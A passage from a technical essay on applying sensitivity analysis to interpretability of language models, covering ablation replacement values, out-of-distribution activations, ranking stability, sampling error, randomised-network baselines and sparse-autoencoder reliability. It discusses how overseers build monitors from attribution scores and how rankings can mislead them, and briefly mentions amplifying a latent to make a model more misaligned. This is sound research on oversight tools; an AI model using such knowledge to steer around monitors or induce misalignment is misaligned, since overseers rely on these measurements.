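They applied the second version to a model of how a contaminant spreads. It had nine uncertain inputs, each uniform within 30% of its nominal value, and the output was the average concentration in a small area. Estimated from 10,000 samples, the total index was largest for the strength of the source. One perturbed distribution increased its lead over the other inputs. Another, which made moderate source strengths and extreme horizontal flow speeds more likely, moved it down to fifth place. Three other inputs had very little influence under every perturbation. An engineer could therefore fix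 those three with some confidence, but should find out more about the input distributions before paying for a better measurement of the source.

The method can also make the indices look more robust than they are. When Hart and Gremaud analysed a model of atmospheric convection in which one input had a skewed distribution, the indices at first hardly moved. This was because every box spanned that input's whole range, including values with almost no probability, and the lowest density in a box limits how far the method can perturb the density there. Dividing that input's range more finely produced larger changes. The method also follows a derivative at the original distribution, so it may miss a larger change further away. It also can't assign probability to values that the original distribution excluded.

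That last limit matters most for language models. An investigator can reweight prompts in the same way, but only those in the sample. Suppose two independent features are each active on a test prompt with probability 0.1, and we want the indices for a probability of 0.5. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, about ten would have both features active, and after reweighting those ten would have to represent a quarter of the new distribution. If the sample contained no such prompts, reweighting couldn't help.

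### The value put in place of an activation

In sensitivity analysis, one distribution does two jobs. It determines the values of the other inputs when the analyst changes $X_i$, and it supplies the new value of $X_i$. Interpretability researchers make these choices separately. They choose a set of prompts, and then they choose the replacement value for the ablation. A squared ablation score has the form

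$$\frac{E\left[(Y - Y_{i \to r})^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y_{i \to r}$ is the behaviour score after the replacement value $r$ takes the place of feature $i$'s activation, and the average runs over the prompts and any randomness in $r$. This equals the total index only when $r$ is a fresh draw from the feature's distribution given the other activations. Researchers mostly use something else.

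The simplest case shows how much the choice of input distribution matters. Suppose increasing an activation by one unit always changes $Y$ by $c$, and the activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts.

| Replacement value | Average squared change in $Y$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $c^2(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$ |
| Mean over prompts | $c^2\sigma^2$ |
| Value from a random prompt | $2c^2\sigma^2$ |
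| Value from a matched prompt | $2c^2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ |

In the last row, $\rho$ is the correlation between the feature's values on the two matched prompts. Suppose $c = 1$, feature A has mean 3 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0 and variance 4. The squared change under zero ablation is 10 for A and 4 for B. Under mean ablation it is 1 for A and 4 for B, and with random prompts it is 2 for A and 8 for B. A ranks first under zero ablation and second under the other two methods.

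These results are all correct, but they measure different effects. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the varying parts of a component's contribution, and later layers may depend on the constant part as they would on a fixed bias term. The other replacements keep the constant part and test only the variation. The difference is small for a sparse latent, which is zero on most tokens and so has a mean close to zero. It can be large for an attention block or an MLP, whose output is rarely near zero.

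A matched prompt lets the investigator choose what to change. Replacing an activation with its value on a prompt that names a different company tests whether the component carries the company's identity, but it also gives the model evidence for a different answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this matched replacement with zero and mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after selecting the 0.1% of neurons most responsible for each kind of task. Matched replacement lowered accuracy the most, which the paper attributes to the method pushing the model towards a wrong answer instead of just removing information. On language tasks, it lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points when applied to the language neurons and by 0.4 points when applied to neurons selected for other tasks.

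The replacement value can also affect which components an investigator finds. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small with four kinds of replacement. When they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time with zero, 69% with values from random prompts, 70% with Gaussian noise and 75% with the mean. Their own method, which measures how much a head's effect grows after other heads are removed, ranked the backup head higher 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the replacement. A better-designed comparison can therefore make the choice of replacement much less important.

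Researchers who attribute predictions to a model's inputs have the same difficulty. *SensX* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2026) notes that the choice of reference input or background distribution can substantially change the results of popular methods. It adapts Morris's walks through the input space to explain single predictions without a reference input. On an artificial benchmark, this method found the two relevant features 95% of the time, compared with 58% for the best version of the alternatives. However, its parameters must suit the application, so the analyst has to choose and defend those instead.

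### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, this must eventually happen. Suppose a network's natural activations have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside. If we combine the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second, we get (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each value occurs naturally on its own.

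Averages have a similar problem. If the natural activations lie on a ring, their average is in the empty middle. Replacing a whole vector with one from a real prompt avoids both problems for that vector, but its combination with the rest of the residual stream may still be abnormal.

The consequence is that a large effect may come from later layers responding to an input they never normally receive. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a direct check. It records a component's normal activations and estimates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It then measures how far a new activation $a$ is from them by the Mahalanobis distance,

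$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

which counts a deviation as larger when it lies in a direction where normal activations vary little. The default rule flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged replacement harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original score difference, and pernicious otherwise.

Anyone who uses this check should first find out what distances are normal. In $d$ dimensions, a typical draw from a Gaussian distribution is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean by this measure, which is nearly 28 for the 768-dimensional vectors in GPT-2 small. The second label, "pernicious", is a reason to repeat the test with a more realistic replacement. It doesn't establish that the effect is spurious, because a component that really drives the behaviour will also have a large effect.

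If an overseer wants to know what a latent does in normal use, zero ablation can introduce error by putting the model in an abnormal state. But if the overseer plans to hold the latent at zero in the deployed model, zero ablation is the right test, because the deployed model will be in that same state.

### Comparing replacement with deletion

Guo and colleagues turned the disagreement between replacement values into a measurement of its own. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, dates from June 2026 and is the one that divides GPT-2 small into 24 attention and MLP blocks. It computes two indices for each block from the same prompts:

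$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$$

The swap index measures the damage from replacing the block's output, at the position where the model answers, with the output from another prompt. The zero index measures the damage from setting that output to zero. If $\delta$ is positive, the wrong content does more damage than no content, and Guo and colleagues say that the block transports content. If $\delta$ is negative, zeroing the output does more damage, and they call the block a substrate that the rest of the computation depends on.

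The table of squared changes shows why this works. With random donors and a constant slope, $\delta$ equals $c^2(\sigma^2 - \mu^2)/(2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y))$, so it is positive when the varying part of the block's output has more effect than the constant part, and negative when it has less. Guo and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers whole vectors and allows for departures from these assumptions.

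Each donor comes from the ten prompts most similar to the original in two respects, the logit difference and each layer's direct contribution to it. This matching is meant to keep the swapped activation realistic, but it made little difference on the main task. The swap index of the first MLP varied between 0.12 and 0.19 with the number of candidate donors, and random donors gave 0.17.

That task was factual recall, with prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The first MLP had a swap index of 0.181, the highest of the 24 blocks, and a $\delta$ of 0.103. It ranked much lower on three standard scores, coming 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logit difference, and 13th by a gradient-based estimate. Yet in one case, replacing this MLP's output with its output from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's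 predictions.

Using other donor prompts helped identify what the first MLP carries. When the two prompts differed in both their subject and the relation they asked about, the swap index was 0.214. It fell to 0.172 when they shared only a subject and to 0.081 when they shared only a relation, so the block mainly carries the relation, such as who owns something. An attention block near the end of the network showed the opposite pattern. Its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject.

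The first MLP's rise from 9th place under zero ablation to 1st under swapping is less clear evidence for swapping than it seems. The zero-ablation ranking averages signed changes, which can cancel as in Morris's original measure, while the swap index averages squared changes. When Guo and colleagues computed a squared index with mean ablation, the first MLP again came first, at 0.103 compared with 0.027 for the next block. Much of its rise may therefore come from squaring.

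They also present the mean-ablation results as confirmation, since the swap index exceeds the mean-ablation index for both blocks they focus on. But in the simple model above, a random donor always produces twice the squared change that mean ablation does, so this difference would be positive for any block whose output matters. In that model, the swap index can also be at most twice the zero index. The measured ratio for the first MLP was 2.31, and the excess over two could be sampling error, but in the larger model Qwen2.5-1.5B the ratio was 5.37. Some of the damage from swapping must therefore come from non-linear effects, which could include the effect of an abnormal combination of activations.

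A pruning check provides more independent evidence. Guo and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked blocks and zeroed the output of all the others at the answer position. The full model chose the right answer on 91.2% of the prompts. The table gives the accuracy, then the share of the original logit difference that remained.

| Ranking used | 2 blocks kept | 4 blocks kept | 8 blocks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
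| Swap index | 70.0%, 78.5% | 75.4%, 50.2% | 81.6%, 76.4% |
| Zero ablation, signed | 57.4%, 26.4% | 78.0%, 44.9% | 81.4%, 63.6% |
| Random blocks | 59.5%, 26.7% | 63.1%, 35.6% | 67.7%, 40.0% |

When two blocks remain, the swap ranking is clearly better, and the pair chosen by zero ablation does no better than a random pair. With four or eight, the two rankings have similar accuracy, though the swap ranking preserves more of the logit difference with eight. The check does not completely favour either method's assumptions, since it takes the blocks chosen by swapping and tests them in a network where most other blocks output zero.

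### What the error bound and the warning flag cover

Two errors contribute to Guo and colleagues' bound on the gap between the swap index and an ideal Sobol' index. The first is the difference between an actual swap and a clean redraw of that block's output, and the second is the dependence between blocks. Both raise the bound more when the logit difference varies little across prompts. Better donors can reduce the first error but not the second. Guo and colleagues calculated both errors in a small simulated network, where the bound held in all 16 settings they kept and the gap was usually well below it. They do not estimate the errors for a real language model.

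An ideal index can't exceed 1, so they treat any measured index above 1 as a warning and don't interpret that block. The warning appeared for three of 72 combinations of block and task in GPT-2 small, none of them in factual recall. In one, where the model had to continue a repeated sequence, swapping the first MLP moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th, and words from the donor prompt took the top places. The warning was useful there because the whole prediction had collapsed.

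The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with Gaussian noise during factual recall, the index was only 0.101, far below the threshold, even though noise is hardly a realistic activation. The flag detects only effects that are too large, so it can miss an unrealistic activation with a moderate effect. The flag can also appear when nothing is wrong, because sampling error can push an index close to 1 above 1. In one of their simulations, a component that behaved exactly as the theory assumes had an index of 1.035.

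The experiments are also narrow, covering two small models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and single-token answers. Guo and colleagues describe how to extend the score to longer answers by adding the logit differences at successive tokens, but they haven't tested this.

### Components that change roles

The other choice, which prompts to average over, can reverse a component's apparent role. Guo and colleagues also analysed the name-completion task from earlier. There, the first MLP of GPT-2 small had a $\delta$ of $-0.122$, compared with $+0.103$ for factual recall, and a late attention block had the largest positive value, $+0.446$. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the factual-recall results alone that the first MLP is also the model's main content channel in name completion.

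These two tasks use very different sentences, so the change could come from the wording or the information. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept both almost constant and changed only the question. Each prompt listed three facts about a small network: whether A linked to B, whether B linked to C and whether A linked to C. The question was either whether the path from A through B to C was complete or whether A had a direct link to C.

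They selected three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream, pushed each head's output in a fixed direction, and measured the response at the later sites. In the smallest of their five models, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on the second head went from $-0.0145$ to nearly zero. The pattern of influence also changed in the other four models, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

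Mohapatra and Bassett also computed ablation scores, which measure how much the correct answer's logit advantage fell when they replaced each site's activation with its mean. They treated each set of scores as a vector and measured how far it rotated between tasks. The ablation scores rotated less than the influence scores, by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B and by about 1 degree in Falcon-H1-7B. But the residual-stream site accounted for nearly all of the effect on the answer in every model, so changes among the heads had little effect on the rotation. When they compared only the three heads, the ablation scores rotated more than the influence scores in two of the four models. A ranking dominated by one component can therefore look stable even when the others change order.

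In another experiment, they left the instruction alone and edited an early activation by adding the average difference between the model's state when reading the second fact and its state when reading the first. The instruction still asked about the first fact, but Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switched to the answer for the second on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Two later heads, which had responded mainly to the first fact, now responded mainly to the second. Random edits didn't change the answers.

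The choice of input distribution affects what an attribution score means because a prompt sets both the values of the measured features and the state of the rest of the network, which determines what those features do. In an AND function, for example, one input affects the output only when the other is true. Mohapatra and Bassett found a similar dependence in Gemma and Qwen models they had fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. When the question asked whether two links were both present, they compared how a later head responded to the same push to an earlier head with and without the other link. The mean square of the response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the other link was present. Because the puzzles are artificial and the researchers chose the heads in advance, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

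How much the selected components vary between prompts also depends on the size of the components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ranked components separately for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks and kept the top 10% each time. When the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, a median of 89% of those kept for a prompt were kept for at least half the prompts in the task. When they were individual neurons, the median was only 4%.

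But the components that recurred within a task also recurred in other tasks. Ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. The neurons that recurred within a task were much more specific to that task. These figures come from integrated gradients and zero ablation, and the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation. A ranking of large components may therefore transfer to new prompts mainly because it contains parts the model always needs, while a ranking of smaller units depends more on which prompts the investigator chose.

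### From test prompts to deployment

An overseer usually has to make a decision about deployment using scores from test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful advice exactly when a fraud latent and an advice latent are both on, and the two latents are independent. The fraud latent is on for 90% of the prompts investigators use to look for this behaviour, but for only 1% of prompts in deployment. The advice latent is on for half the prompts in both settings.

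| Setting | Fraud latent, first-order | Advice latent, first-order | Fraud latent, total | Advice latent, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 9% | 82% | 18% | 91% |
| Deployment | 50% | 0.5% | 99% | 50% |

The ranking of the two latents reverses under both indices, although the network is identical. On the test prompts, fraud is nearly always present, so whether the model gives harmful advice depends mostly on the advice latent. In deployment, fraud is rare, so the fraud latent matters more. An overseer who used the test ranking to build a monitor would choose the advice latent, which would raise an alarm on half of all prompts. The reversal matters less for suppression, because removing either latent prevents every harmful answer in both settings. However, suppressing the advice latent would also interfere with half of the model's ordinary work.

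The swap index of about 0.18 for the first MLP in factual recall is an average over the different kinds of question in a single test set. Guo and colleagues found an index of 0.93 for questions about ownership and 0.57 for occupation, but 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations they checked. The index could therefore be far from 0.18 in a product that mostly answered one kind of question.

If deployment differs from the test only in how common each kind of prompt is, the investigator can reweight the test results. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they noticed that their matched donors involved the same relation too often. Reweighting the pairs to correct this changed the first MLP's index from 0.181 to 0.197, still the highest of the 24 blocks. This result is reassuring about the choice of donors, but they didn't test a different mix of questions.

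Reweighting works only if the model processes prompts of the same kind the same way in testing and deployment. If users give longer instructions, or combine topics that the tests kept apart, a latent may have a different effect at the same level of activity. The investigator then needs new measurements on prompts from deployment, or on the closest substitute. If the behaviour is rare, those prompts may yield too few failures for a ranking, and the investigator will have to rely on test prompts and disclose the difference.

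### Reporting a range of ranks

In practice, an investigator should choose several input distributions, state them, and report each feature's rank under all of them. A reasonable set would include the test prompts, a sample of ordinary use, and prompts weighted towards the use that most worries the overseer. The value used to replace a feature's activation should depend on the decision the analysis is meant to inform. If the overseer plans to clamp a latent at zero, the investigator should ablate it to zero. If the aim is to learn what information the latent carries, values from matched prompts are better, and values from random prompts provide a check on the matching.

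Suppose we rank latents using each combination of three sets of prompts and two replacement values, which gives six rankings. A latent in the top ten of all six is a good candidate for closer study. One that ranks 3rd on test prompts and 400th on ordinary use may still be worth suppressing, but the overseer should know that the evidence for suppressing it comes from the test prompts, which averaging its ranks would hide.

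Hart and Gremaud give similar rules for interpreting their own results. An input whose index is near zero under every perturbation is probably safe to ignore, while one whose index starts near zero but rises under some perturbation needs caution. If two inputs swap ranks, the analyst shouldn't claim to know which is more important. They also warn against giving each input a separate interval. The indices of two inputs can both vary widely without changing order, and overlapping intervals would wrongly suggest that the order was uncertain. For the same reason, an investigator should rank all the features within each distribution before working out the range.

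The reweighting method can reuse the existing runs to add a deliberately unfavourable mix of the same prompts to the list, with almost no extra computation. This is most useful for a feature that the overseer is about to dismiss, since it may reveal a plausible mix of prompts in which that feature matters. The range still covers only the distributions on the list, so a narrow range from six similar sets of prompts is weak evidence that a ranking will hold in deployment.

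## Cost, sampling error and the choice of features

Ranking features under six combinations of prompts and replacement values takes about six times as much computation as ranking them once. For a large dictionary, even one ranking by total index takes a lot of computation.

### Two tables of samples

The usual way to estimate variance-based indices starts with two tables of random inputs, $A$ and $B$. Each has $N$ rows, one per model run, and $d$ columns, one per input. For each input $i$, the analyst makes another table, $C^{(i)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Row $j$ of $C^{(i)}$ then matches row $j$ of $A$ in everything except $X_i$, so any difference between the two outputs comes from $X_i$. The Jansen estimator of the total index averages the squared differences:

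$$\hat{T}_i = \frac{1}{2N\,\hat{V}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\right)^2$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the sample variance of the outputs for $A$. The same runs also give the first-order index. Rows of $B$ and $C^{(i)}$ have only $X_i$ in common, so the more closely their outputs agree, the more $X_i$ explains alone. Putting $f(B_j)$ in place of $f(A_j)$ in the formula and subtracting the result from 1 gives $\hat{S}_i$.

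Evaluating the model on $A$, $B$ and all $d$ versions of $C$ takes $N(d+2)$ runs. With ten inputs and $N = 1{,}000$, that is 12,000 runs. Engineering studies usually have tens of inputs at most, and the two applications that Mazo and Tournier analyse have 12 and 10. With the same $N$, a dictionary of two million latents would take about two billion runs. At 1,000 runs per second, one ranking would take 23 days.

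Sparsity greatly reduces the number of runs. Suppose the rows are activations at real tokens, with about 300 latents active at each, roughly the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues reported for their dictionaries. If a latent is zero in both rows, swapping it changes nothing, so the investigator can skip that run. At most about 600 swaps per pair of rows can have any effect, so the total falls to about 600,000 runs. But a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of being active in any of the 2,000 sampled rows. About 98% of such latents would therefore get an index of exactly zero, whatever they do when active. For these latents, as for rare failures, the supply of examples is a tighter limit than computing time.

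### Screening, grouping and surrogates

Engineers with too many inputs usually screen them first, for example with Morris's method, and compute sensitivity indices only for those that pass. With 100 inputs left and $N = 1{,}000$, the second stage takes 102,000 runs. Screening works for networks too, because gradient-based attribution can score every latent at once.

Treating many inputs as one also reduces the number of runs. Jansen's formula works for any group of inputs if the analyst swaps all the group's columns together, so the number of runs depends on the number of groups. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied this to image classifiers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 inputs. Fel and colleagues divided each image into an 11 by 11 grid and faded each of the 121 regions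 towards a plain background by a random amount. With $N = 32$, estimating the total index of every region took $32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ runs.

They checked the rankings by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall, and so a better ranking. For one network, the total index scored 0.121 and a random order scored 0.235. Hiding one region at a time scored 0.350, worse than random. One explanation is that hiding only an eye or only the mouth may barely affect face recognition, while hiding both may affect it a lot.

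The ranking settled before the indices were precise. In a version with a 7 by 7 grid, the ranking from 1,000 runs had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the ranking from 10,000 runs. The method was less successful on text. When Fel and colleagues ranked the words in film reviews for the language model BERT, the total index scored 0.66 and removing one word at a time scored 0.53, where lower is better. Their masks removed half of the words on average, often including the critical ones. When they removed far fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

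An investigator can use a grid to group neighbouring pixels, but latents have no neighbours, so they have to be grouped by something else, such as similar directions or descriptions. A group's index also doesn't show which members matter. If only one latent in two million mattered, an investigator could find it by repeatedly halving the dictionary and keeping the half with the larger index, which takes about 21 rounds. If hundreds of latents each contributed a little, both halves would matter every time and the search would not narrow.

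The third way to reduce computation is to use a surrogate, a fast model that an analyst trains on a limited number of real runs and then uses in place of the original. Surrogates are very effective for slow simulations with ten or twenty inputs. With two million inputs, a surrogate would need an enormous training sample unless the analyst assumed that most inputs had no effect, and it couldn't estimate the effects of latents that were never active in the sample. Surrogates are therefore more useful after screening, as are the tree ensembles described earlier for estimating interactions. Latent attribution is itself a very simple surrogate, because it approximates the network with a linear function around each prompt.

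### What a screen can miss

Every later step depends on the screen, because investigators never measure the features it rejects. A gradient screen can reject a saturated feature, a dormant backup, or a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel across prompts. For example, keeping only the top eight of GPT-2 small's 24 blocks by any of the three standard scores would have discarded the block that Guo and colleagues ranked first in factual recall.

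Investigators can test some of the rejects to see how much the screen is missing, but a small test gives a weak guarantee. If 300 randomly chosen rejects all turn out to be irrelevant, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of them matter overall. In a dictionary of two million latents, that could still mean missing about 20,000 relevant ones. It is better to sample more heavily from the rejects that the screen is most likely to get wrong, such as those whose scores varied a lot between prompts, and to run the screen again with the top features ablated.

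### Sampling error in a ranking

Even without screening, a ranking depends on which prompts were sampled. As *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) explains, each feature's score is an average over sampled values, so the scores are uncertain, which makes the ranks based on them uncertain too.

The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without any new model runs. Guo and colleagues drew 500 pairs with replacement from their 500 pairs of prompts, recomputed the indices, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each block's results is its confidence interval. The share of resamples in which one block scores higher than another estimates the probability that the first truly outranks the second.

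*Mutual Information for Explainable Deep Learning of Multiscale Systems* (2020) computes an interval for each input's rank in a similar way, but draws new samples from a surrogate instead of resampling old ones. Such an interval accounts for sampling error but not for error in the surrogate.

The probability that one latent outranks another is more informative than the separate intervals that Hart and Gremaud warned against. Suppose latents A and B have average scores of 0.10 and 0.08 over 100 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their 95% intervals are about 0.08 to 0.12 and 0.06 to 0.10, which overlap. But if the scores are correlated at 0.9 across prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.0045, so the gap of 0.02 is more than four standard errors and A almost certainly outranks B.

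Another problem with a large dictionary is that the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be high by luck. If none of two million latents had any effect, about 100,000 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level, and the highest score would typically be about five standard errors above zero. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a latent would need a p-value below 0.000000025. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected latents. If it selects 100, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0000025.

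It is often easier to choose the top 100 latents on half of the prompts and test them on the other half. The multiple-testing correction then has to cover only 100 tests, and the selection does not bias the scores on the second half. Bootstrapping the original prompts would not remove this bias, because every resample is drawn from the same data used to select the latents.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites work in which attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave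 plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Correcting for many comparisons removes only the easiest cases. In harder ones, a result is far better than chance but no better than a random network would give. The paper's solution is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

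Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

The experiments used 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A probe for the location of named places in Pythia-160m gave a more positive result. The token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The test can therefore show either that a network has learned something or that a method found structure already present in the text.

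Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on randomized and trained versions of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, a language model could describe the latents about equally well in both. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that autoencoders for trained and untrained copies of Pythia-70m explained about the same share of variance. However, Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while in later layers those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens.

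*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer and which kinds of explanation they considered, then report its error, uncertainty and performance against randomised alternatives. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. For example, when a behaviour depends on an OR of two features, keeping either feature alone preserves the behaviour, so that test can't distinguish between "the first does it", "the second does it" and "both do it". A larger sample wouldn't help, but turning on each feature separately, as in the restoration test described earlier, would show that both matter.

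The strongest reply is that most of these results concern what a method can find in activations, while an attribution concerns behaviour. A random network passes on much of the structure in its input, so a probe that finds sentiment there is correct about the activations and misleading only as evidence of learning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made a well-behaved model more misaligned by amplifying one latent. A random network could not provide this kind of evidence, because it produces no coherent advice to corrupt.

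I think this reply succeeds for claims that a feature influences a behaviour, but not for claims about what the feature means or how the model normally uses it.

 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an intervention can succeed without recovering the computation that the unmodified model performs.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders while forcing each latent's direction to stay close to a random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. The constraint still leaves considerable room for learning, and the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when they froze the directions completely. But even that is high enough to show that a successful edit is weak evidence that the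 model itself uses a latent's direction.

The same kind of test works for latent attribution and needs no new model runs, because the investigator already has a score for each latent on each pair of misaligned and acceptable answers. The investigator repeatedly swaps the two labels at random within each pair and records the highest average score in the whole dictionary each time. These maximums show how high the top score could be by chance, and they account for the size of the dictionary.

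### When the features are themselves estimates

A dictionary of latents is itself an estimate from a training run, so any mistakes in it carry over to the ranking. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. A bootstrap over prompts doesn't capture this error because it keeps the dictionary fixed.

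The most visible mistake is reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents leave out. An investigator can treat this remainder as one more input and compute its sensitivity index to measure how much of the behaviour the dictionary can't explain. Even when the remainder is small, the latents that researchers have interpreted may explain little. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an autoencoder that reconstructed 99.7% of the variance at the position where a model completes a name. The fifteen latents that the researchers had interpreted as carrying name information accounted for only 30.7%.

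Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones, either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A rare feature behind a rare failure could therefore be missing from the dictionary.

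Larger dictionaries often split a concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general latent does not activate when a more specific one does. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra if algebra has its own latent, because training penalises having both active.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents fail to respond to their own concept. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked for ten similar passages, and measured the share of these that also activated it. They call this share the latent's sensitivity, in the sense used for medical tests. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million.

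Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 to at most a fifth. The passages don't seem to be at fault, since human judges found 79% of those that got no response indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare latents and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the latents they sampled from the largest dictionaries, so the averages may not hold for the rest. If a fraud latent responds to only half of all fraudulent requests, ablating it will show about half of the concept's average effect.

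### One concept, ten latents

Splitting the most important concept across several latents can push it down a ranking even when every latent works perfectly. Suppose six concepts each appear in 10% of prompts. Fraud raises the behaviour score by 3, and each of the other five raises it by 1. We score each latent by the average squared change in the behaviour score when we set that latent to zero, so a single fraud latent scores $0.1 \times 3^2 = 0.9$ and each of the others $0.1 \times 1^2 = 0.1$.

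A larger dictionary might have ten fraud latents. Each might respond to a different type of fraud, so that only one is active at a time, or all ten might respond to every fraud and each contribute a tenth of the effect.

| Fraud latents | Score of each | Sum of their scores | Score of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten, one per type of fraud | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten, all active together | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

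With ten latents, fraud falls from first place to below all five other concepts, so an overseer who read only the top five would miss it. Ablating the ten together gives 0.9 again in both cases. Adding their separate scores gives the same result only when one latent is active at a time, because squaring ten small effects and adding them gives much less than squaring their sum.

An investigator who uses group scores has to decide which latents belong together, ideally before seeing their scores. Latents with similar directions or descriptions are obvious candidates, and a general latent should be grouped with the specific ones that may have absorbed part of it. Large groups tend to score higher because they contain more latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends comparing any ablation with ablations of random components of matched size. For the fraud group, that means random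 sets of ten latents, preferably about as active as the ten in the group, since ablating latents that are almost never active would have too little effect to make a useful comparison.

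## How attribution scores mislead overseers

An attribution score is useful to an overseer only if it tracks what happens when someone changes the feature. Researchers can test this by scoring a set of latents, changing each one in turn, and comparing the scores with the effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports this test for sparse-autoencoder latents in GPT-2 small.

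### Scores compared with measured effects

The task was to tell positive sentences in film reviews from negative ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed took the layer 7 activations at the last token of each sentence and expressed them using a dictionary of 32,768 latents. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict sentiment from the latents. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times difference to score each latent's contribution to the probe's output, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.

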